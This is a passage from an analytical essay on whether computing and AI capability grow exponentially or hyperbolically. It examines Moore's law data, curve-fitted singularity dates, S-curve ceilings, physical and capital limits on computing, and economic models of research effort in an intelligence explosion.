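In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi denied that the industry had kept to any regular doubling. He argued that Moore's law had become popular partly because people could choose both its definition and the data that supported it. Moore's original claim about the cheapest chips to make had turned into claims about the most complex chips, then processing power, then whole computers, and finally prices. The popular doubling time of eighteen months did not come from Moore, who protested, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years".

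Researchers also have to choose how to date a chip. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi thought one could also date them to 1983, based on shipments. A seven-year difference is enough to make an irregular trend look straight or a straight one look bent.

Tuomi then counted the transistors on Intel's processors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The doubling time therefore lengthened, whereas in hyperbolic growth it shortens. The count then jumped, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. The first Celeron of 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million.

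Over the whole period, however, Moore's two-year rule fit the data well. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average of one doubling every 2.04 years. Tuomi calculates that the two-year rule overestimates the Pentium 4's count by only about 10 million, while the popular eighteen-month rule overestimates it by 1.4 billion. His evidence therefore counts much more against the popular rule than against Moore's own.

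Prices are harder to measure because a new computer does more than an old one. Economists compare machines sold at the same time to estimate how much buyers pay for extra speed or memory, then subtract the value of these improvements from the change in price. Tuomi reported that studies available around 1990 had found adjusted prices falling by 20–30% a year, and concluded that prices halved every 45 or 32 months. These figures are wrong because they are the doubling times for growth of 20% and 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23.

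Kurzweil's reply to Tuomi objected to errors of this kind. His broader answer was already in the 2001 essay, which treated Moore's law as only the fifth in a series of technologies. In his view, each technology follows an S-shaped curve and gives way to the next, so irregular transistor counts do not refute a trend in computing speed per dollar. This is a fair defence of his choice of measure, but it does not establish how fast that measure improved. Some estimates that Tuomi cites support Kurzweil, while others contradict him.

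| Computers and period | Fall in adjusted price per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |

The desktop figures, from Ernst Berndt and colleagues, show a strong acceleration. The last row is Ariel Pakes's estimate, made with a different method for almost the same years as the row above it. The two estimates differ by slightly more than the whole acceleration since 1976.

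Better methods may also account for some of the apparent speed-up in the literature. In the 2007 article, Nordhaus notes that early studies found annual price declines of 15–30%, while more recent ones found 25–45%.

### Clock speed, transistors and AI chips

The clock speed of personal computers is a clear example of accelerating growth that stopped. In the US data that Tuomi reports, average clock speed rose about fourfold in the decade after 1976, doubling every five years. From 1986 to 1995 it rose somewhat less than tenfold, doubling roughly every 2.8 years, and after 1994 it rose faster still. If the doubling time had kept falling along a straight line through the first two values, it would have reached zero around 2003. Anyone who made that extrapolation in the 1990s would have seen the acceleration continue for the next few years. Clock speed then stopped rising in 2007.

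Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, about 1,900 times as many as the Pentium 4 of 2000. Transistor counts thus doubled every two years, the same pace as in the previous three decades, although the H100 is also a much larger chip.

Because clock speeds had stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to perform more operations at the same time. Graphics processors did this to the greatest extent and became the main chips for AI. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, performance per chip doubled every 1.2 years and performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Epoch AI estimates the same doubling time for performance per dollar across all AI chips sold since 2023, so there is no sign that price-performance growth accelerated over the decade. The lower end of Epoch AI's range is 1.4 years, which is still longer than the one year that Kurzweil reported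 in 2001.

The shift to parallel chips fits Solomonoff's model, in which the number of machine researchers grows, better than Yudkowsky's, in which each researcher gets faster. Dividing one machine researcher's calculations among many chips speeds it up only to some extent, because steps that depend on earlier results cannot start until those results are ready.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
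|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2.8 years (1986–1995) | No growth since 2007 |
| Transistors per chip | 2.0 years (1971–2000) | 2.0 years (2000–2022) |
| Price-performance | 1.5–1.7 years (1940–2002) | 1.7 years (AI chips, since 2023) |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | No long series | 9 months (since 2024) |

The two price-performance figures cover different machines and tasks, so their agreement is partly luck. Still, if growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time would be much shorter now than in the 1950s, since a dollar buys billions of times as much computing as it did then. A constant growth rate over such a range implies a growth exponent very close to 1.

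Only the world total grows strikingly fast, and about 56% of that growth, measured logarithmically, comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at the present rate, the doubling time of new capacity would lengthen from nine months to 1.7 years.

Spending could still be part of a feedback loop if more capable AI earns more money, which then pays for more chips. To support a hyperbolic model, spending would have to grow at a rising percentage rate as computing power increased. A few years of rapid investment cannot show this, because an ordinary boom looks the same while it lasts. The hardware figures also leave out software improvements, which can make the same chips do more useful work, and the growing number of people needed to keep hardware improving.

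### Blow-up dates from fitted curves

Some authors fit a hyperbola directly to the data instead of using doubling times. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen (2026) did this half in jest with five measures of AI progress: language models' scores on the MMLU general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code written by the Copilot assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour on the preprint server arXiv.

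The fitted curve was

x(t) = k/(t* − t) + c

where k and c are constants. For each measure, Pedersen tried many values of t* and looked for one that fitted better than both earlier and later dates. Only the papers about emergence had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four, the fit kept improving as t* moved further into the future, where the hyperbola becomes indistinguishable from a straight line. Removing the papers pushed the date to the edge of whatever range the program searched. After publication, a reader found mistakes in three MMLU scores. Correcting them did not change the date by even a millisecond, because MMLU had no influence on it.

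Pedersen jokingly concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerated. The first half of that conclusion claims too much. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not follow a hyperbola for long, however much the machines improved. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting, so a straight line for that measure means exponential growth. The Copilot series had only two points, and a hyperbola of this form can be made to pass through both.

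The method has a more general flaw that also affects the papers. It compares a hyperbola with a straight line, but exponential growth is also curved. Matching the hyperbola's curvature to that of an exponential with doubling time D puts the best-fitting t* roughly 2.9D after the middle of the data, provided the data cover only a few doublings. A quantity that doubles every two years would therefore appear to reach infinity about six years after the middle of the record, and that date would keep moving later as new data arrived.

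Other dates come from big history, a field that treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one story. Theodore Modis compiled a list of milestones from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, and Kurzweil used it in his 2005 book. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by the number of years between successive milestones to get a rate of change, and found that it closely followed

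rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. At this rate there was about one milestone per thousand years in Roman times and one per century around 1829. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same curve, with a blow-up in 2027. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called the pattern exponential and did not notice that his own chart showed a hyperbola. The 2045 date was Kurzweil's choice and did not come from this curve.

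The fit is extremely close, but the way people choose milestones could produce it. People know recent history in more detail and tend to divide it more finely. Suppose that each event on a list is half as old as the one before. An event that happened *a* years ago is then followed by another after *a*/2 years, so the rate of events is 2/*a*. This is a hyperbola with a numerator of 2, very close to the fitted 2.054, and it reaches infinity when the author compiles the list. An author who chose milestones the same way in 1500 would have found a blow-up date near 1500. Panov and Modis worked independently, but both looked back from around 2000, so the agreement between their dates is weak evidence of a coming event.

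Korotayev does not expect an explosion in any case. He thinks the date is more likely to mark an inflexion point, after which the pace of change will slow.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer a mechanism for these curves and show how poorly the curves determine a date. In their model, new things come from combining existing ones. M elements can form about 2^M combinations, but large combinations are less likely to succeed. If each additional element multiplies the chance of success by α, the rate of innovation is proportional to (1 + α)^M. Every innovation raises the rate by the same percentage, as in Moravec's equation for computers that do all the research. For Modis's milestones they estimate α at 0.67, so each milestone makes the next arrive 67% faster.

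| Series | Fitted blow-up date | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's milestones | 2058 | ±18 years |
| Panov's milestones | 2016 | ±3 years |
| World population, 1000–2020 | 2084 | ±0.6 years |
| World economic output, 700–2018 | 2048 | ±0.4 years |

Korotayev had obtained 2029 and 2027 for the same two types of milestone series. The dates vary so much because they are sensitive to the interval between milestones at the start of the curve. Bellina and colleagues start the curve in 1970 with an interval of 45 years, which puts the blow-up 45/0.513, or about 88, years later, in 2058. With an interval of 30 years, the date would be 2029. Their list also places the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor 50 years before 2020, about 20 years too late. If the other recent milestones are misplaced by as much, the corrected blow-up date would be about 2038.

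The small errors for population and output understate the uncertainty because they assume that the chosen curve is correct and passes exactly through the last observation. This fit puts the population blow-up 57 years later than the 1960 equation did, a difference far larger than the stated error of either.

Bellina and colleagues make the same point using von Foerster's remark about Charlemagne, but they take it to mean a singularity around 1100, about 300 years after Charlemagne's time. The 1960 paper meant that Charlemagne's forecast would have been within 300 years of the 2026 date. Even on this more favorable reading, the forecast would have covered every year from about 1727 to 2326.

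The model's prediction of infinity depends on treating milestones as a continuous flow. Bellina and colleagues also calculate the milestones one at a time. In that version, the last interval of 45 years is followed by one of about 30, which puts the next milestone in 2045, the same year as Kurzweil's singularity. The one after that arrives around 2065, several years after the continuous version reaches infinity. They call the 2065 prediction purely speculative.

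Their fifth series, US patents, is closer to a record of technology and has no blow-up date. The number of patents grew very quickly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since then.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis rejects the idea of runaway growth. He argues that natural growth processes that look exponential eventually turn out to be S-shaped, and that some important trends are already slowing. Fitting a hyperbola cannot show when such a slowdown will begin, because the equations contain none of the outside limits that would cause it, as Bellina and colleagues note of their own models.

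## Physical limits, resource limits and S-shaped curves

A finite world contains finite matter and energy, so no physical quantity can grow in it forever, whether exponentially or hyperbolically. According to Surf Wiki's *Technological singularity*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, also object that technologies have usually improved faster and faster for a while, then leveled off rather than growing hyperbolically. World population stopped growing hyperbolically when birth rates fell.

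The philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked extrapolation in *Singular Simplicity*. He argued that Moore's law predicted well partly because chipmakers adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums keeping to it. They never denied that it would meet physical limits, while believers in the singularity extended it indefinitely and applied it to other fields. For example, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected this method to be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that sending each bit takes great concentration, a limit that can't be seen in the trend. He was right about that, but we can't tell from his argument how far away the limits on computing are.

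### The logistic curve

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, which follows

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/M)

where M is the ceiling. While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and x grows exponentially at the rate k. As x approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. Multiplying out gives kx − kx²/M, which Ord describes as exponential growth with a damping term that starts very small and eventually dominates. The solution is

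x = M / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the midpoint, at which x is half the ceiling and its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k.

The early part of this curve contains almost no information about M. When x has reached a fraction q of its ceiling M, an exponential that matched the curve at the start is higher than x by a fraction q/(1 − q) of x. The table applies this formula to a quantity that at first doubles every two years.

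| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Gap between exponential and S-curve today | Years until the growth rate has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 6 |
| 100 | 1% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 40 |

Measurements of computing power are rarely accurate to 1%, so the last three cases could not be told apart in practice. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis considers the exponential and logistic curves clearly different once the gap between them reaches 15%, which happens when the logistic curve is at about 13% of its ceiling. The difference can take longer to show in real data. An exponential fits total US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve does, although by 1951 production had reached about 20% of the logistic curve's ceiling.

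### Forecasting the ceiling

Modis nevertheless estimates how much growth remains. He argues that a process still below 10% of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits. A trend that is already changing society should therefore have room to grow only about 7- to 14-fold, which he thinks is too little for a singularity.

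Transistor counts are a counterexample. In 2012, Modis expected Moore's law to deliver less than another eightfold increase. Counts doubled about every two years from the Pentium 4 to Nvidia's H100, which implies a rise of about 32-fold in the ten years after his forecast, though the H100 is larger than the Intel processors he plotted. The flaw is in inferring a ceiling from impact. A curve that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it, but the increase could also be a billionfold.

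His other forecasts have a mixed record. Using a logistic curve fitted to data up to 1988, he predicted a ceiling for AIDS of 2.3% of US deaths, and the next decade of data matched the forecast. In 2005 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, though he thought a second wave of growth was possible later. Well over half of the world's people are now online.

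Modis also fitted two curves to world population. One, based on data from 1900 to 2009, flattens this century at no more than about 10 billion people. The other, based on data since the time of Christ, levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He gives the second ceiling an uncertainty of ±75%, which is surely too small. The population in 2000 was about 0.3% of that ceiling. At that level, a logistic curve and an exponential differ by about 0.3%, much less than the errors in ancient population estimates.

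In a later article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that an exponential trend in historical milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve predicts the next one around 2033. This is weak evidence because Modis decides what counts as a milestone.

### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology saturates, but replies that a new one then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Suppose that each technology improves computers a thousandfold over 20 years and is then replaced by the next. Computing power then doubles every two years on average, even though each technology follows an S-shaped curve. Overall growth becomes hyperbolic only if each technology completes its rise in less time than the one before, and it stops when a technology saturates without a successor.

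Kurzweil's list of five computing technologies shows that successors have existed so far, but a list compiled in hindsight includes only the transitions that succeeded. One transition partly failed when clock speeds levelled off. Parallel chips kept the number of operations per chip growing, but nothing comparable restored growth in the speed of sequential steps.

Modis argues that the chain of successive S-curves follows a larger S-curve. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. He argues that technologies last longest in the middle of the larger curve, so once their lifetimes begin to shrink, the larger curve is nearing its end. If product names change three times as often as before, the underlying technology should be about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil interprets the same shortening of lifetimes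 as a sign of acceleration.

Both readings go beyond the evidence. Short lifetimes also occur at the start of Modis's larger curve, and companies can rename products at any time. His examples also had obvious upper limits, set by the number of stable elements and the size of Italy, while the limit for computing depends on physics.

### How far physics allows computers to improve

A computer that erases a bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 as heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800 transistors, and that about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at a time. If each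 switch erases one bit, the H100 uses around 500,000 times the minimum energy for each operation.

CMOS, the current chip technology, will probably stop well short of Landauer's limit. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, and charging the wires between transistors takes more. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 but has doubled only about every 2.7 years since then. If the slower pace continues from the H100's launch in 2022, chips in 2026 can still become about 75 times as efficient and will reach the limit around 2043. The uncertainty in the estimate moves that date by about six years either way.

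The estimate excludes optical connections, carbon nanotubes and reversible computing, which might go further. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) calls reversible computing the only way around Landauer's limit. An AND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so its output usually does not determine its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs and in principle need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations can carry out any computation, although correcting errors still uses energy.

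The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the speed limit for a one-kilogram computer. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, which gives

operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Setting E = mc² for one kilogram gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, however the computer is designed. To reach this speed, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Keeping its errors under control would require a flow of 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun.

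Lloyd also considered ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and each could perform about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^40. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the ultimate bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation, but it lowers the figure for ordinary matter only to about 10^39.

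An advanced AI chip in 2026 performs roughly 10^16 low-precision operations per second. If the chip and its module weigh a kilogram, performance would have to double 80 times to reach Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter. At the recent pace for AI chips, one doubling every 1.2 years, this would take 96 years. Lloyd counts elementary logic steps, and one chip operation contains perhaps a few hundred of them. Correcting for this removes about eight doublings.

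The speed of light limits how fast computers can get more than it limits how many there can be. At the H100's clock speed, light travels 16 centimetres per cycle, so a signal takes more than 1,800 cycles to cross a data centre 300 metres long. Ten doublings of clock speed would cut the distance per cycle to 0.16 millimetres, and 33 doublings would cut it to less than the width of an atom. This limit therefore applies to Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on researchers that keep getting faster, long before it applies to Solomonoff's, which relies on more researchers.

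The speed of light also limits the supply of resources. Ord notes that the Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and that growth beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic, because the volume within reach increases with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, so even steady doubling must end.

### Electricity, memory and capital

Some limits are much closer. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if chips became free, computing would get only about 11 times cheaper. If the free chips also reached the limit of CMOS efficiency, computing would get about 2,200 times cheaper, or 11 doublings of price-performance. Further gains would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

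The supply of electricity matters as well as its price. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips have the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. That many H100s would draw about 10 gigawatts, and a thousand times as many would need about three times the world's average electricity output. If AI chips used all the electricity now generated and ran at the CMOS limit on energy efficiency, their total computing power would be about 70,000 times today's, or 16 doublings.

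Moving data also uses energy. Reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic performed on it. Chips save energy by using each number many times after fetching it, but faster arithmetic is of little use if memory cannot supply data fast enough. Demand from AI data centres also caused a shortage of memory chips in 2026.

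Data centres take years to build. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet started rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, and some of those leases begin as late as 2031 (Wachter and Wachter, 2026, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*).

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
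| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. If spending kept doubling every year after 2026, it would equal all US private fixed investment by about 2029, which leaves room for about three more doublings. This is only a rough guide, because part of the money is spent abroad. The estimate for 2027 already implies that growth will slow to 44%, from 98% the year before.

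This ceiling could rise if AI makes the economy larger. Wachter and Wachter reason that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending, so one can infer from their spending how much profit growth the firms expect. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. However, this is only evidence of expectations, and investors also expected high returns from telecommunications in the 1990s.

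### Nordhaus's tests

If computing removes the economy's other limits, economic statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether a period of explosive growth is approaching, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of these tests.

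| Test | Nordhaus's result | Update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but a century or more away | "Strong evidence" |
| Capital is rising faster than output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share is rising | Yes, but over a century away | "Mild" to "strong evidence" |
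| Statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford researchers, who track 12 indicators, see no decisive evidence of transformation either. They assign the label "strong evidence" by comparing recent data with a forecast that holds each trend flat from 2010, so an indicator can receive it just by continuing an old, slow trend, as capital's share of income has done. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, but that it would take several more periods of such growth to confirm a trend.

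The tests are good evidence that explosive growth has not started, but weaker evidence about when it might. Nordhaus got his estimate of a century by extending past trends, a method that fails for hyperbolic growth. For example, the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) equals 1 at t = 0 and reaches 10 at t = 0.9, but a straight line drawn along its initial slope does not reach 10 until t = 9.

### How a ceiling changes the halving series

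Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who studies the brain, argued that a self-improving machine would run into limits on how big and fast computers can be. According to Surf Wiki, he expected it to reach the same level as ordinary progress, only slightly sooner. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, n doublings take 4(1 − 2^−n) years. The table compares these times with those for steady doublings every two years to show how much sooner the machine would reach a given ceiling. The ceilings apply to different quantities, so they indicate only the range of possible distances to a limit.

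| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Example | Doublings | Years, steady | Years, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI spending equals US private fixed investment | 2.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | – | 3.3 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 2,200 | Price-performance with free chips at the CMOS limit | 11 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 70,000 | All of today's electricity at the CMOS limit | 16 | 32 | 4.0 |
| 10^10 | – | 33 | 66 | 4.0 |
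| 10^24 | Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter | 80 | 159 | 4.0 |

If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, growth ends soon after the third doubling, and feedback reaches the ceiling only three years sooner than steady growth would. Hawkins would then be right, and the prediction of an explosion would fail. A ceiling ten billion times the starting level allows 33 doublings, 30 of them in the last six months before year 4. Steady growth would need another 62 years to reach the same level. In this case the ceiling rules out infinite growth but leaves the rest of the prediction almost unchanged, unless a minimum time for each round of improvement slows the doublings first.

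Nearer limits could prevent an intelligence explosion or stop it far below the ultimate physical limits. Without economic growth, capital allows only about three doublings of spending, while the physics of present chips allows 11 or more doublings of price-performance. Beyond hardware, Ord adds that the best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible algorithm, and that training data leave out much of what people know but never put into words.

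Growth would also slow before it reached the ceiling. Adding the logistic damping factor to the continuous version of the series gives

ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2) s²(1 − s/M)

where s is the machines' speed, starting at 1. The percentage growth rate peaks when s is half of M. If M is 10, the doubling time shrinks from 2.2 years to just under ten months, then lengthens again. At its fastest, this supposed explosion would be slightly slower than the recent growth in new AI computing capacity, which has doubled every nine months since 2024.

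## The rising research effort behind each doubling

Progress can slow long before computing reaches a physical limit, because each improvement may take more work to find than the last. Hanson criticized the halving series in 1998 for leaving out this extra work. Economists have since measured it, and it changes the series much less than one might expect.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced a theory of growth that, as Ord notes, several recent models of self-improving AI take as their starting point. Its central equation is

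dA/dt = d L^a A^(1−b)

where A is the level of technology, L is research labour and d is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent a accounts for duplicated work. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If a is 0.75, doing so raises progress by only 68%.

The exponent b allows for the exhaustion of easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect on the percentage growth rate:

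(1/A) dA/dt = d L^a / A^b

When b is zero, a given workforce raises the level of technology, A, by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Kremer and Solomonoff both assumed this. When b is above zero, the percentage that the same workforce adds each year shrinks as A rises. In the long run, A grows only as t^(1/b), which is slower than any exponential.

Exponential growth therefore requires research labour to keep growing. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^a must rise as fast as A^b, so technology grows a/b times as fast as research labour. This ratio is the returns to research, r = a/b. If r is 5, technology doubles five times for each doubling of research labour.

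Now suppose that machines do the research and that L is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1 + a − b)

The growth exponent p is 1 + a − b, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Growth can therefore be hyperbolic even as ideas get harder to find, provided research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

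These are "effective" researchers, a measure based on spending rather than headcount. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues divided the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average income of college-educated men in the United States. If that income is $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on research has 100 effective researchers, even if it spends half the money on equipment. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if companies pay them less.

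Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers grew by about 6.8% a year, doubling every ten years. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year, doubling every two years. They argue that any recent slowdown would only strengthen their finding. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. If no research effort is lost to duplication, so that a is 1, b is about 0.2.

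The 18-fold figure depends on which research spending is counted. Weighting each company's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers the rise to 8-fold, and a broader count raises it to 26-fold. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, mostly because the company itself grew from a young firm with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

Chips had the lowest b of any field in the study, even though research effort on them rose very quickly. For the productivity of the whole US economy, b is above 3, so each doubling takes more than eight times the research effort of the one before. For corn yields, b is between 4.5 and 7.2. A feedback loop that worked only by raising general productivity would therefore slow down, while one that improved chips might accelerate.

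### The halving series with rising effort

In the original series, machine researchers run twice as fast after each doubling and finish the next in half the time. If each doubling also takes g times as much work as the last, each period is g/2 times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of two years, the total is

2 / (1 − g/2) years

provided that g is below 2. At g = 2, growth is exponential. Above 2, the doublings take longer and longer.

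The 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain about 21.5 two-year doublings. An 18-fold rise over that many doublings gives g = 18^(1/21.5), or about 1.14. The periods are then 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and the blow-up comes after 4.7 years instead of 4.

| Count of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | g | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise (the original series) | 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
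| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8 | 1.10 | 4.5 |
| Main estimate | 18 | 1.14 | 4.7 |
| Broad count | 26 | 1.16 | 4.8 |
| Intel alone | 347 | 1.31 | 5.8 |
| Rise needed to prevent a blow-up | 3 million | 2.00 | never |

This is surprising, because critics usually cite the 18-fold rise as evidence against explosive growth. One of them, the philosopher David Thorstad, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. He is right that the decline compounds, but the speed of machine researchers would compound too. Over those 21.5 doublings, the number of transistors per chip rose about 3 million-fold. Machine researchers whose speed had risen as much would have had 3 million times the labour for problems 18 times as hard. Human researchers had no such gain in speed, so a workforce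 that stayed at its 1971 size would have needed more than 200 years to make the same improvement.

### What the calculation assumes

The 4.7-year figure depends on labour being the only scarce input. Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, including equipment and materials, and in the series all of it rises in proportion to machine speed. If doubling the machines' speed raises effective research effort by only 41%, because laboratories and test equipment do not improve as quickly, the blow-up takes 10.5 years. If the gain in effort is below 14%, it does not cover the rising difficulty, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

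A hard bottleneck has a greater effect. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Suppose that a tenth of the work behind each doubling always runs at its original speed, and that g is 1.14. The doubling time falls from two years to six months by the sixth doubling. It then lengthens, because the slow tenth of the work grows by 14% with each doubling, and is back to about two years by the eighteenth. The first eighteen doublings take 18 years, compared with 36 at the steady pace, so machine researchers double the average speed of progress without causing an explosion.

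Thorstad lists several possible bottlenecks in hardware, such as mining materials, building factories and supplying energy. He thinks people could speed up these processes, but not make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. I think this is a stronger objection than the 18-fold rise, because a single slow step is enough to prevent the blow-up.

The calculation also assumes that duplicated research does not slow progress. Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with a at 0.75 and found that research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. The change in a lowers b to about 0.15 but leaves r at 5, because the historical record determines only the ratio of a to b. The series still reaches infinity, but after 5.8 years, or 8.2 years if a is 0.5.

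Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is worse when research expands suddenly than when it expands over decades. In an explosion, research labour would double within months, so the historical value of a may be too favourable. This matters more for Solomonoff's growing community than for Yudkowsky's faster researchers, because researchers who only speed up gain no new colleagues whose work they might duplicate.

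Another problem is that the measure counts a computer by its cost, not its speed. Chip designers in 2014 had far more computing power for their money than those in 1971 and, as Sullivan pointed out, they depended on it. If that computing power counts as research labour, total effort rose by much more than 18-fold. It should not be the only thing counted, because people did the parts of the work that computers could not. If it were, and if it had grown as fast as transistor counts, g would be about 2 and there would be no blow-up. The prediction of a blow-up therefore depends heavily on whether new machines can take over the work that people did, or only add to the computing power that engineers already use.

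### Chess ratings and the measure of progress

All these calculations treat research labour as proportional to computing power. In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued in posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, that machine intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while the computers and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. On the Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the points in their games.

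Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then intelligence at time T grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody can be sure whether machine design behaves this way. He thought it very plausible, based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, and he thought those who predict an explosion had the burden of proof.

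Some readers objected, as Ord later did, that Elo is a logarithmic scale. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) accepts that a scale without the logarithm would predict results equally well. Chess programs improved linearly on the Elo scale, by about 50 points a year, which means that their odds against a fixed opponent grew exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years.

Felten still considered Elo the natural scale, because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and use it to divide players into classes of equal width. Those are good reasons to rate chess players with it, but they are irrelevant to how much faster a better machine would improve computers. A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that games only show which players are better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but noted that other tasks have natural measures,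 such as the error rate in recognising images.

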